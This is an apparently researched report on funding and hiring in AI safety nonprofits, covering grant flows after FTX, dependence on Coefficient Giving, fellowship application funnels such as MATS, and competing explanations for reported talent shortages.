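All the numbers in this example are invented. A nonprofit has ten staff, each costing $15,000 a month including pay, taxes and office space. It spends $150,000 a month and has $1.8 million in reserves, enough for 12 months. It has applied to renew its main grant and is considering two more hires. If no other money arrives, its options look like this:

| Decision | Monthly cost | Months until the money runs out |
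|---|---|---|
| Keep ten staff | $150,000 | 12 |
| Add one now from reserves | $165,000 | 10.9 |
| Add two now from reserves | $180,000 | 10 |
| Add two now with a one-year grant of $360,000 | $180,000 | 12 |
| Add two now with a two-year grant of $720,000, paid at once | $180,000 | 14 |

Losing two months of reserves can force a director to announce layoffs before a funder has decided. Suppose the funder is expected to answer in five months and the director wants to give staff three months' notice before closing. With ten staff, the director has until month nine to decide whether to close. With twelve, the deadline is month seven. If the answer comes three months late, the director of the larger team has to warn everyone about layoffs a month before hearing it.

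The one-year grant restores the full 12 months of cover, but it also increases the amount the nonprofit must raise for the following year from $1.8 million to $2.16 million. That is a good reason to ask a funder about renewal before hiring. But if the nonprofit waits, it loses several months of two people's work, and its preferred candidates may take other jobs.

### Funding since FTX

Before November 2022, AI safety nonprofits had two very large funders, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The Future Fund ended when FTX collapsed. A funder's bankruptcy is worse for an employer than an ordinary refusal to renew a grant, because a funder that declines to renew normally pays the rest of the current grant. A bankrupt funder can't pay what it has promised, and its creditors may try to recover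 what it has already paid. A nonprofit that had hired people because of a promised payment could owe salaries it had no income to cover.

The figures for three funders show how uneven the following years were:

| Year | Coefficient Giving | SFF | Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Not given | $33 million | About $5–6 million |
| 2024 | $168 million | $41 million | About $5–6 million |
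| 2025 | $351 million | $35 million | $1.2 million |
| 2026 | More than $1 billion expected | $64 million | $1.5 million; closed in August |

The Coefficient figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and cover technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. The other figures come from Manifund. The table starts after the collapse, so it doesn't show how much money the field lost or how many nonprofits froze hiring.

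The table shows that small grants can become scarcer even when large nonprofits are getting more money. In 2025 Coefficient more than doubled its commitments, while the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported individuals and new projects, made only 20 grants, down from 100 to 200 a year through 2024. Its managers blamed its closure partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work. BlueDot has since taken over much of this kind of giving, with 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by 1 November 2026. Most were far too small to pay a salary. The 95 grants for people changing careers averaged about $59,000, and the rest averaged about $3,000.

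Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) budgeted about $40 million for its 2025 call for technical safety research, which covered 21 research areas, with more available if the applications were good enough (Longterm Wiki, 2026). The planned $40 million would be about 11% of the funder's commitments that year, so an organisation that read only the open calls would have underestimated how much money was available.

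Funding grew faster in 2026. In August alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. But commitments are a poor measure of new jobs, because funders count the full value of a multi-year grant when they commit to it. Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, is due more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three. Together these grants add $138 million to commitments but pay for only about $58 million of work a year. Coefficient also encourages the organisations it funds to buy more computing power and pay higher salaries, so a nonprofit can spend much more without hiring many people.

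### Nonprofits that expanded

Several nonprofits have linked new funding to growth. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) said that commitments made in 2025 would let the research nonprofit FAR.AI expand significantly. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, according to Coefficient. BlueDot's chief executive said in October 2026 that the organisation had grown from six to 20 people in six months and would reach about 50 within another year.

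Some of these jobs began with small grants made when funding was scarce. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes how four people with budgets to give away through Manifund granted $143,000 to the research group Timaeus in August 2023, and how Timaeus later merged with Resolution. Manifund published this account while raising money for the same programme, so it had good reason to choose a success.

MATS is growing unusually fast for an established organisation. MATS's *Recruiting Lead* (2026) advertises for its first dedicated recruiter, who will help it fill more than 40 full-time positions over the next year and double its team. Forty hires would be about a tenth of the 440 a year estimated earlier for the whole field, based on the lower estimate of the field's size. If each new person costs $180,000 a year, as in the invented budget above, 40 of them would cost $7.2 million a year, more than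 three times the top of the range in Coefficient's AI governance call.

MATS has to hire while it is still building the department that will do much of the hiring. It planned to hire a head of HR and a chief operating officer at about the same time as the recruiter, who will write job descriptions, design work tests and set up a system to track candidates. MATS asked for applications for the recruiter job by 8 April and was still accepting them in August. If the search took that long because MATS couldn't find the right person, it may also have delayed the other hires. MATS offered $120,000 to $170,000 for the job, based in Berkeley, and discouraged entry-level recruiters from applying. Even an organisation that trains newcomers may therefore not want them for the jobs it most urgently needs to fill.

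### Dependence on Coefficient Giving

Much of this growth depends on one funder, Coefficient. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's hiring needs, puts Coefficient's share of philanthropic funding for AI safety at "likely way over 50%". By Manifund's figures, Coefficient gave $409 million of about $566 million in 2025, or 72%. The $409 million is higher than Coefficient's own $351 million because Manifund counts two funds in full. For 2026, Manifund expects about $1.85 billion in total and $1 billion from Coefficient, which would reduce its share to 54%. These percentages are rough because Manifund counts some money twice when one funder gives through another, and it had no 2025 figure for one of the larger funders.

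The other funders are not all independent of Coefficient. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are Coefficient's main donors, and Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. If he lost interest in AI safety or lost much of his fortune, nonprofits could lose money from both funders at once.

A second funder would make the ten-person nonprofit from the earlier example less likely to lose all its income. If each funder has a 20% chance of refusing to renew, the nonprofit has a 20% chance of losing everything with only one funder. With two funders who each pay half and decide independently, it has a 4% chance of losing everything and a 32% chance of losing half. The average loss is the same, but after losing only half its income, the nonprofit could survive on its reserves for 24 months instead of 12 while it looks for a replacement.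 The second funder offers much less protection if the same event would make both refuse.

Dependence on Coefficient also affects which jobs exist. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Coefficient doesn't fund some categories of projects because of constraints on its public position. An organisation in one of those categories may be unable to hire even if it has good staff and a good plan.

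Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, thinks effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. AI safety organisations may have learned this too but be unable to act on it. Some deliberately leave part of their budget for other funders to cover, but money from other sources is scarcer.

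### The shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient says staff time, not money, is the main limit on its impact. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker now at another funder, that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers. If they distributed all of the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026, each would handle $31 million to $62 million on average. The number of grantmakers is uncertain because job titles vary. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI teams alone, so Hazell's estimate either excludes many of them or leaves few grantmakers elsewhere.

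In May 2026 Coefficient expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Coefficient extended the application deadline because too few people had applied, and said it often hired fewer people than planned in a round. When a good candidate turned down an offer, it often hired nobody instead.

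One commenter found this hard to believe. SFF hires part-time evaluators for a month or two, and they direct millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. The commenter, who had sometimes been an evaluator, named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that could use another $10 million. The commenter argued that if SFF's method works, Coefficient should be able to do the same.

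The post's author replied that SFF's evaluators mainly choose among applications, while Coefficient's new staff would spend much of their time finding gaps in the field, designing organisations to fill them and looking for founders, which takes more time per dollar granted. Coefficient had closed one call for proposals to free staff for this work. The author added that a good nonprofit can be short of money because it may want other funders, its extra work may fall below Coefficient's standard, or it may be waiting for someone to investigate its renewal. The reply is convincing about the new organisations but less so about the waiting renewals, which Coefficient could give to temporary evaluators at the risk of some worse decisions.

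Funders have expanded their teams. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, grew from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient's technical safety team tripled over the same period. Coefficient has also simplified its approvals, so a typical grant needs active agreement from only one person besides the main investigator. It confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after the first conversation and approved $10 million for a mathematician's new institute after 12 days. In September it said it was hiring aggressively, but on 15 October its careers page had no open roles, only a form for expressing interest.

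Funders also hire from one another. Michael Belinsky, who led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds academic research, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July. By November, Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor and was late announcing the results of two calls for proposals. The delay held up any applicant who planned to hire a researcher with the money, though Belinsky's departure may not have caused it.

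### Money expected from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its charitable pledges are much larger than any existing AI safety budget, but very little of that money has reached AI safety nonprofits. The next table separates grants made by December 2026 from forecasts.

| Source | Granted by December 2026 | Promised or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $527 million in identifiable 2026 grants | More than $1 billion for the year |
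| OpenAI Foundation | Several hundred million dollars paid, across all subjects | At least $130 million for AI resilience |
| Anthropic, the company | $40 million to Public First Action, which advocates AI safeguards | Fund holding about $74 billion in shares, for various causes |
| Anthropic employees | No total for AI safety | About $23 billion in pledged shares, plus the company's match |
| Anthropic's founders | No total for AI safety | 80% of their shares, or $112 billion at the offer price |

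The Coefficient figure is the $287 million in two funds' public grant lists plus three large grants that Manifund found missing from those lists. The figure may include some grants for work outside AI safety, and any other unpublished grants would raise it.

*Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) explains that the money promised by Anthropic, its employees and its founders will reach charities at different times. The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund but hasn't said when the fund will distribute anything. It also matches employees' donations, adding three shares for every one that longer-serving staff pledge. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will use donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no annual deadline for passing the money on. The founders' pledges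 aren't legally binding, and most of their shares could stay locked for up to a year after the company's share offering.

These sums change with the share price. The fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match were together worth about $156 billion at $95 a share, but about $144 billion four days later at $87.64. As an illustration, if 1% of the lower sum went to AI safety over five years, that would be $288 million a year, roughly 16% of what Manifund expects the whole field to receive in 2026. It would pay for many jobs, but most would probably begin in the second half of 2027 or later, because an employee who donates shares in spring 2027 still has to choose a recipient, and the recipient still has to hire.

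The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, had assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, of which $40.5 million went to 208 American community organisations (OpenAI Foundation, *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, 2026). In October 2026 it gave another $50 million to 163 nonprofits for community services, arts and journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

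The foundation's AI resilience programme, which covers AI model safety as well as biological and computer security, is more relevant to AI safety jobs. In June the foundation said the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by 1 November it hadn't published a list of recipients. Only three people were publicly known to work on the programme, although the foundation was advertising for a programme officer for AI model safety. By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments across all its subjects over eight months. Without a list of recipients, outsiders can't tell how much of this money will pay for safety researchers.

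The expected donations have already affected hiring indirectly. Coefficient says it is paying for growth now partly because organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use new donations well. If the donations come late or go mostly to global health and animal welfare, Coefficient may have to keep paying for the larger teams itself or let some shrink when their grants end.

Some nonprofits will also have to decide whether to take money from Anthropic's shareholders. An organisation that tests Anthropic's models may find it harder to publish a bad result if those shareholders pay its staff. One possible alternative is Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety work in Europe and Asia and accepts no donations from major AI companies or their employees. Astralis planned to raise around $100 million in 2026, but it doesn't take unsolicited applications.

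## How many people apply for each opening

New funding can create openings, but a candidate's chance of getting one also depends on how many other people apply for it. The usual measure is applicants per opening, which is the number of applications an employer receives divided by the number of people it hires or wants to hire. For example, 300 applications for three jobs is 100 applicants per opening.

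The pass rate of a stage is the share of people entering it who go on to the next. If an employer passes 20% of people at the application form, 25% at the work test and 20% at the interviews, it hires 1% of applicants (0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2). Someone who has reached the interviews has a 20% chance of being hired on average, which is much higher than the overall rate.

### Chance per application and chance per person

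Despite its name, applicants per opening counts applications, and one person may have sent many of them. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to 20 of 40 openings, each opening takes one person, and nobody takes two jobs:

- Applicants per opening: 1,000 × 20 ÷ 40 = 500
- Chance per application: 1 ÷ 500 = 0.2%
- Chance per person: 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4%

If everyone sent only ten applications, there would be 250 applicants per opening and a 0.4% chance per application, but the chance per person would still be 4%. Competition depends on the number of people per opening, which is 25 in both cases:

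applicants per opening = people per opening × applications per person

One person can still gain by applying to more openings. Someone who applies to all 40 while everyone else applies to 20 has about an 8% chance, which lowers the others' chances. If everyone applies to all 40, the number of applicants per opening rises to 1,000 and nobody is better off.

The 4% is also only an average. If 100 of the 1,000 people are much stronger than the rest and take all 40 jobs, each of those 100 has a 40% chance and the other 900 have none. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London, warned applicants against treating its acceptance rate as their own chance. A commenter on its *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* expected real applicant pools to have a few people with a very good chance and a majority with almost none.

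### The MATS funnel in summer 2026

The most detailed figures for any AI safety programme come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, which covers the fellowship's summer 2026 cohort.

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the third stage | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
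| Got a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranking | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

That is about 17 applicants per offer. The 63 people whom mentors ranked but who got no offer went on a waiting list.

In the first stage, MATS used an AI language model to remove applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. In the second, a model scored each person's materials. For empirical research, half the score came from research skills, 35% from technical skills and 15% from soft skills. MATS multiplied the research part by 0.6 for people whose experience was far from the mentors' subjects, so 80 out of 100 for research skills added 24 points to their total instead of 40. The second stage removed 1,187 people, more than any other. In the third, applicants chose mentors, who reviewed and ranked them.

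| Track | Applied | Reached third stage | Ranked | Offers | Offer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |

Applicants could choose several tracks, and the table counts each person in every track they chose. The 2,203 applicants made 3,465 choices, and the 126 people who received offers are counted 186 times. If someone who chose both empirical research and theory received an offer, it appears in both rows, whichever kind of mentor made it. The table is therefore a poor guide to which track is easiest to enter.

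These figures need checking before anyone relies on them. The analysis names no author and appears on a separate website from MATS's own. MATS (2026) dates it 10 May, and a technical note there ends with "Saved to project memory", which suggests that an AI agent wrote at least some of it. The commentary also wrongly claims that compute infrastructure applicants passed most stages at higher rates than empirical ones, when the table shows lower rates at every stage. It puts the number who reached the third stage at about 600, which may refer only to the empirical track.

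The main totals are still plausible. MATS planned for 120 fellows that summer, and *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026), a guide for applicants, puts the acceptance rate at about 5%.

The 5.7% is harder to compare with earlier years because it is unclear which group of applicants it is based on. For summer 2025, MATS accepted 4.3% of first-stage applicants, but about 7% of those who completed every stage. The programme became easier to enter if the 5.7% is a share of all first-stage applicants, and harder if it is a share of those who completed every stage.

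### Other fellowships

The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) received 631 applications for a past summer fellowship, interviewed 80 people and accepted 31, which is about 20 applications per place. Fewer than half of the applications were for AI, because the programme also covered subjects such as climate change and nuclear weapons. ERA had planned about 20 places, which would have meant about 32 applications for each, but added more because so many applicants were excellent.

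Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that trains people for AI safety careers, received 6,000 applications for the latest round of SPAR, its part-time online research programme, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expected to accept well over 500. Pivotal usually accepts around 3% of applicants to its research fellowship, according to Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026) in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*. The Cooperative AI Foundation received 240 applications for 14 PhD fellowships, 35% more applications than the year before (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 2026). The figure for Anthropic's fellowship is second-hand, from *Roadmap through AI safety programs*.

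| Fellowship | Applications | Places | Applications per place | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, autumn 2025 | More than 2,000 | 32 | More than 62 | At most 1.6% |
| Pivotal, 2026 | Not given | About 25 | About 33 | About 3% |
| ERA, older round | 631 | 31 | 20 | 4.9% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 17 | 5.7% |
| Cooperative AI PhD, 2026 | 240 | 14 | 17 | 5.8% |
| SPAR, latest 2026 round | 6,000 | More than 500 | Fewer than 12 | More than 8% |

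Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to unpublished data used in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. The paper estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. Programmes look for similar people, so their decisions aren't independent. If they were, someone who applied to five programmes with a 3% chance at each would have about a 14% chance of at least one offer. One student applied to seven programmes and received offers from three, including ERA, but not from MATS. That student added seven applications to the field's total but could take only one full-time place.

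### Jobs

Public counts for individual jobs are scarcer and vary more. One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for one special projects post. In *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* (Ball, 2025), a job seeker reported on about 25 applications to organisations connected with effective altruism, across several causes. Most of those jobs had attracted 300 to 400 applicants, and one at Coefficient Giving had attracted more than 1,200. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that her five hiring rounds there had each drawn 91 to 137 applicants, with an average of 111.

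She also doubted that every employer was getting hundreds of applications from effective altruists, because the 80,000 Hours board listed 715 jobs at the time and she estimated that only 5,000 to 10,000 people considered themselves part of the movement. Ball answered that many applicants probably came from outside it. Neither had figures for the jobs that attract few applicants, which candidates are less likely to hear about or discuss. Ball was thinking mainly of communications, fundraising and similar work, so these numbers are weak evidence about competition for research or security jobs at frontier labs.

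Comparing 17 applications per MATS offer with 670 for one job exaggerates the difference in competition, because MATS uses one application for about 100 mentors. If each mentor had run a separate round and each applicant had entered five, there would have been 87 applications per offer, with the same number of people and places.

### Interviews with applicants and employers

The figure of 670 applications comes from a 2026 study based on 25 interviews. Eighteen were with experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety, and seven were with leaders of organisations and people who recruit or match candidates. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law, government, healthcare and operations.

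Hiring managers and professionals broadly agreed that openings attract many applicants. The managers described receiving hundreds of applications for single jobs, and the professionals knew colleagues who were also considering a move into AI safety. Some had heard about AI risk through the news, while others had lost jobs in government, nonprofits or large technology companies. Accounts of how long employers initially spend on each candidate ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes.

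Employers disagreed more about the quality of applicants. One leader was "so impressed" by their operational experience, and a hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people a round who looked ready to advance. Other recruiters complained about AI-written applications, and some found real experience didn't always lead to good work. At one organisation, candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

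The study helps show what happens in hiring, but not how often. Most of the professionals came forward because of the researchers' previous article about problems in AI safety recruitment, so people with bad experiences were probably more likely to take part. The researchers also didn't separate those who had already found work from those still looking. Seven interviews are too few to represent employers, and outsiders can't check the 670 figure because the study doesn't name the organisation.

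### What inflates the count

A shorter application form makes applying worthwhile for people with a lower chance of getting a place. Pivotal's calculator includes a hypothetical undergraduate who values an hour at £20, would gain £12,500 from a place after subtracting lost earnings, and gets £10 worth of learning from the application process. Applying is worthwhile for this undergraduate at any chance above 0.56% if it takes four hours, or above 0.16% if it takes 90 minutes.

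In April 2026 Pivotal shortened its main application form so that it takes most people under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. It also offered $1,000 to anyone who recommended a successful applicant. Both changes can attract people with almost no chance of getting in, who lower the acceptance rate without making it harder for a strong candidate to get in. They can also attract good candidates who underestimate themselves and would not otherwise have applied, which adds competition.

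Repeat applications inflate the count too. ERA's 631 applications came from 556 people, because some applied in more than one subject. MATS had only seven duplicates in its summer 2026 count, but many people apply again to later cohorts. The five cohorts in MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* received 7,022 completed applications in total, but from fewer people than that. Returning applicants still compete for places each time, and they do better than first-timers, mainly because they get through the early stages more often.

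Applications can also grow faster than competition if programmes add places. Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and one of its staff guessed that acceptance rates across the field had stayed about the same for two years. SPAR's acceptance rate, by contrast, was about 20% in autumn 2025, and 500 places for 6,000 applications would lower it to about 8%. Kairos said that many of the additional applications were weaker, and that the number of good ones had risen more slowly.

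AI tools make it easy to produce a plausible application for almost any job. One person who replied to Ball guessed that more than 800 of the 1,200 applications to Coefficient Giving were careless or automated and had no chance. Employers in the interview study also received CVs that matched the job description too perfectly to be genuine. One recruiter called some applicants and found they couldn't discuss the experience on their CVs.

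Applicants who invent their experience rarely get the job, but they can take an honest candidate's place in the early stages. If an employer invites 50 people to a work test and 15 of them have invented their experience, only 35 places remain for everyone else. A recruiter who spends 30 seconds on each CV is unlikely to spot them.

MATS ran its applications through Pangram, software that estimates how much of a text an AI model wrote. Applicants with higher estimates did worse in selection, possibly because reviewers disliked the writing or because weaker applicants relied more on AI. MATS had no clear rule against AI-written text, and the analysis recommended an explicit policy.

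### How many applicants an employer might hire

The share of plausible candidates depends on the standard used. At MATS, 519 people were good enough for a work test or interview, about four for every offer. Mentors ranked only 189, or 1.5 for every offer. That probably undercounts capable applicants, because a mentor with one or two places has little reason to rank everyone who could do the work.

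For jobs, the best available starting point is the hiring manager's figure of 20 candidates a round. If 20 of 670 applicants were qualified and the employer hired one of them, each of the 20 would have a 5% chance, compared with an average of 0.15% for all applicants. This is only an illustration, because the 20 and the 670 may come from different employers. The 20 candidates also looked ready for the next stage, which is a lower standard than being ready to hire. The work trials show how many could fail later.

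*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives a much bleaker account, based on anecdotes, in which hundreds apply for generalist jobs and almost none meet the employer's expectations. Barnes of 80,000 Hours similarly wrote in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a forum discussion from early 2026, that applicants often had great credentials but lacked the skills or knowledge of the field that the job required. These accounts are compatible with the hiring manager's if most of the 20 promising candidates fail a later test.

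The number of plausible candidates also affects whether employers should limit applications. In the same discussion, one commenter supported closing a vacancy after about 70 applications, to save the time of applicants with little chance. If 20 of 670 applicants are qualified and they apply in random order, the first 70 will include only about two of them on average, and there is about an 11% chance that they will include none. But the order may not be random. More than half of ERA's applications arrived in the last three days, so an early limit would favour people who heard about the opening first.

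## Why employers report a shortage while hundreds apply

An employer is talent-constrained if a lack of suitable people limits its output more than a lack of money does. 80,000 Hours promoted this idea in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), applying it to problems where the main difficulty was finding people with specific skills. Many readers misunderstood it. 80,000 Hours accepted part of the blame in *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* and explained that fields lack specific skills but are rarely short of talent in general.

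An employer that reports a shortage may be short of any of three things:

| What is scarce | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Applicants | Few people apply, and wider advertising or higher pay leads to more hires |
| Applicants above the employer's standard | Many apply, almost none pass, and the employer would hire another good candidate at once |
| People to supervise new staff | The employer rejects people it considers good enough, but hires more of them after it gains a manager |

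So many people apply that a general lack of applicants is unlikely, but some jobs still attract few. Several participants in *AI safety is maturing*, a 2026 study of hiring for generalist jobs, said their open rounds had drawn few applications.

Repeated advertisements are better evidence that employers can't fill a job. In a comment on *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, someone who worked on animal advocacy careers said employers had readvertised 18% of about 380 high-impact jobs between 2021 and 2024, compared with 2.5% of other jobs. But the high-impact group included jobs chosen because they needed scarce skills, so a higher rate was likely anyway. A second advertisement also doesn't show whether the applicants were weak or the standard was too high.

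### The supervision argument

A lack of supervisors could explain why employers turn away promising applicants and still report a shortage. The argument has four steps:

1. New researchers need regular guidance from someone experienced.
2. Few people can provide it, and each can guide only a few newcomers before the quality of the work falls.
3. Employers therefore hire people who can work alone.
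4. Few newcomers then get the experience they need to become supervisors, so the shortage continues.

The 23 interviews that MATS Research conducted in late 2025 support the first three steps. Participants said that many talented juniors were entering the field but there were too few senior people to train them, even at organisations with money to hire. Employers relied heavily on endorsements from trusted colleagues because they had no spare time to deal with hiring mistakes.

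MATS Research called its report a synthesis of impressions and didn't say how many participants held each view. It chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and interviewed few people in governance. MATS also runs a fellowship that supplies supervised experience, so it benefits if employers believe such experience is scarce. It found that some larger organisations had headcount limits, which are a separate problem from a lack of supervisors.

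The fourth step has less support, since fellowships give thousands of people some supervised experience every year. But some employers said a three-month project was often too short to show whether a fellow could work independently. How much this slows the field down depends on three quantities:

growth in supervisors = juniors per supervisor × share of juniors who become supervisors each year − share of supervisors who leave each year

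Suppose, using invented percentages, that each supervisor has five juniors, and that each year 10% of juniors become supervisors and 15% of supervisors leave. The number of supervisors then grows by 35% a year (5 × 10% − 15%). If employers fill only one of every five junior positions, the number shrinks by 5% a year (1 × 10% − 15%). This calculation leaves out supervisors hired from other fields, who could make up the difference.

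#### Changes since 2024

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams, Jones and colleagues, draws on 31 interviews that MATS conducted in the winter and spring of 2024, each lasting between 30 minutes and two hours. It sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly, Connectors develop new lines of research, and Amplifiers manage people and projects. Safety teams at frontier labs and organisations with fewer than 10 staff most wanted Iterators, while organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers.

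MATS began its 2024 project to check the claim that a lack of research leaders was the field's main constraint, and found it only partly true. The claim applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even they often needed someone good with people more than someone with new ideas. In the comments, a co-author estimated that a new manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators.

By late 2025, the lack of senior people had become the central finding. Employers still wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experimental work. Demand for Amplifiers was also growing.

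The change may be smaller than it looks. Different people conducted the two sets of interviews, and the later set covered more governance work. In a comment on the 2024 report, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team said that managers were already the team's most important hiring need.

### Shortages by role

In 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who ran AI safety organisations. According to *Survey results*, they had the most trouble finding excellent chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. More supervisors would do little to ease the shortage of Mandarin speakers or European citizens, but a good chief of staff could take over some of the management work that keeps senior researchers from supervising.

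Several of the leaders said that one to three years of relevant experience, plus a short course or fellowship on AI safety, could be enough for jobs outside technical research. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* suggests how this may fit with the demand for senior people. Hiring managers at more than ten organisations wanted people who could lead work independently, and a few impressive projects could demonstrate that ability as well as a long career. BlueDot used these findings to promote its own course, so it had a reason to encourage newcomers.

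The review from May 2026, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, gathered about three years of published material on hiring needs:

| Type of work | Who is scarce | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Senior researchers, research managers, security specialists | MATS interviews, surveys and job postings |
| Policy and governance | People who know both AI and policy, experienced political operators | A 2023 post and unpublished data |
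| Operations and fieldbuilding | Senior operators, people who know the field well | Interviews, forum posts and anecdotes |
| Grantmaking | Grantmakers, especially experienced ones | Accounts from funders' staff |
| Leadership | Possibly directors and founders | Anecdotes |

The review doesn't independently confirm the supervision argument, because much of its evidence on research came from MATS. It also found that many research fellowships leave places empty despite receiving so many applications, which counts against the argument. If those programmes have mentors available, they must consider the remaining applicants too weak. The data behind this finding were unpublished, so outsiders can't check how many places stayed empty.

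Organisations can usually hire people from outside AI safety for finance and legal jobs, but for programme management and similar work they often want someone who already knows the field, and have to choose between committed junior candidates and experienced ones who don't share the organisation's aims.

*AI safety is maturing* drew on seven interviews and one written response, and found that the shortage of generalists was uneven. One small research organisation had solved its problem by filling its operations job through a referral. Several participants thought a senior professional could learn enough about AI safety within weeks. A commenter who had run a regional AI safety group doubted this and warned that someone without a good grasp of strategy would be hard to promote. If the participants are right, employers could relieve much of the shortage by hiring experienced outsiders.

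### Other explanations

Training programmes may be producing the wrong mix of people. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the field's biggest shortage was now of generalists rather than researchers. That summer it helped run a three-month residency for generalists, described in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. The residency had about one participant for every 80 people expected to finish a technical research fellowship in 2026.

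Organisations have reason to be careful about training operations staff on the job. A commenter on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* pointed out that poor operations work can damage an organisation, while weak research mostly wastes a mentor's time. The emphasis on training researchers helps explain why generalists are scarce, but it can't explain a shortage of senior researchers.

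Some employers also make jobs harder to fill by the way they define them. Five of the professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, the 2026 study based on 25 interviews, described vacancies that combined several distinct jobs. Four said employers used titles and terms that specialists from other industries would not search for or understand. Combining jobs is reasonable for an organisation with eight staff that can't afford a specialist for each function, but it is harder to justify for one with 50. The need to combine jobs doesn't justify using unfamiliar titles at an organisation of either size.

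Low pay could produce a shortage of senior people even while hundreds of others apply. BlueDot reported that the organisations it spoke to had fewer than 50 staff and couldn't match large technology companies' salaries. These organisations looked for people with motives beyond pay, which excludes some experienced people with families or mortgages. If the higher salaries that Coefficient Giving encourages fill senior jobs that had stayed empty, that would be good evidence that pay was part of the problem.

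The harshest criticism is that employers set their standards too high because they have enough applicants to do so. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Barnes defended employers partly by pointing out that new staff are hard to integrate. The person who started the discussion replied that an employer with 300 good applicants will choose the one who needs the least training, so the claim that more people are needed can mislead applicants. He contrasted this with technology companies during the pandemic, which expanded quickly and trained people who weren't perfect fits.

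He added that organisations with money should spend it on middle managers and training if new staff are hard to integrate. He has a point, because yams and colleagues found that organisations often succeeded in hiring managers with little background in AI safety. Small employers still have reason to be cautious, since, as another commenter noted, a company of Google's size can take more risk on each hire.

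### When waiting makes sense

Some employers would rather leave a job unfilled than risk hiring the wrong person. Several professionals in the 2026 interviews found this odd in a field that readily takes risks with grants. A commenter with experience in financial services said companies there accept some bad hires and consider unfilled jobs the bigger risk.

80,000 Hours defended slow hiring in the 2018 post *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*. A small organisation can train only a few people at a time, so a bad hire takes a place that a better candidate could have had. One unhappy employee can also demoralise a team and temporarily undo the work of several good hires.

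A simple calculation shows when these costs justify waiting. Apart from the $20,000 for a hiring round, which the author of *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* used, the figures are invented:

- An employee costs $15,000 a month and, if good, does work worth $30,000. An empty job therefore loses $15,000 a month.
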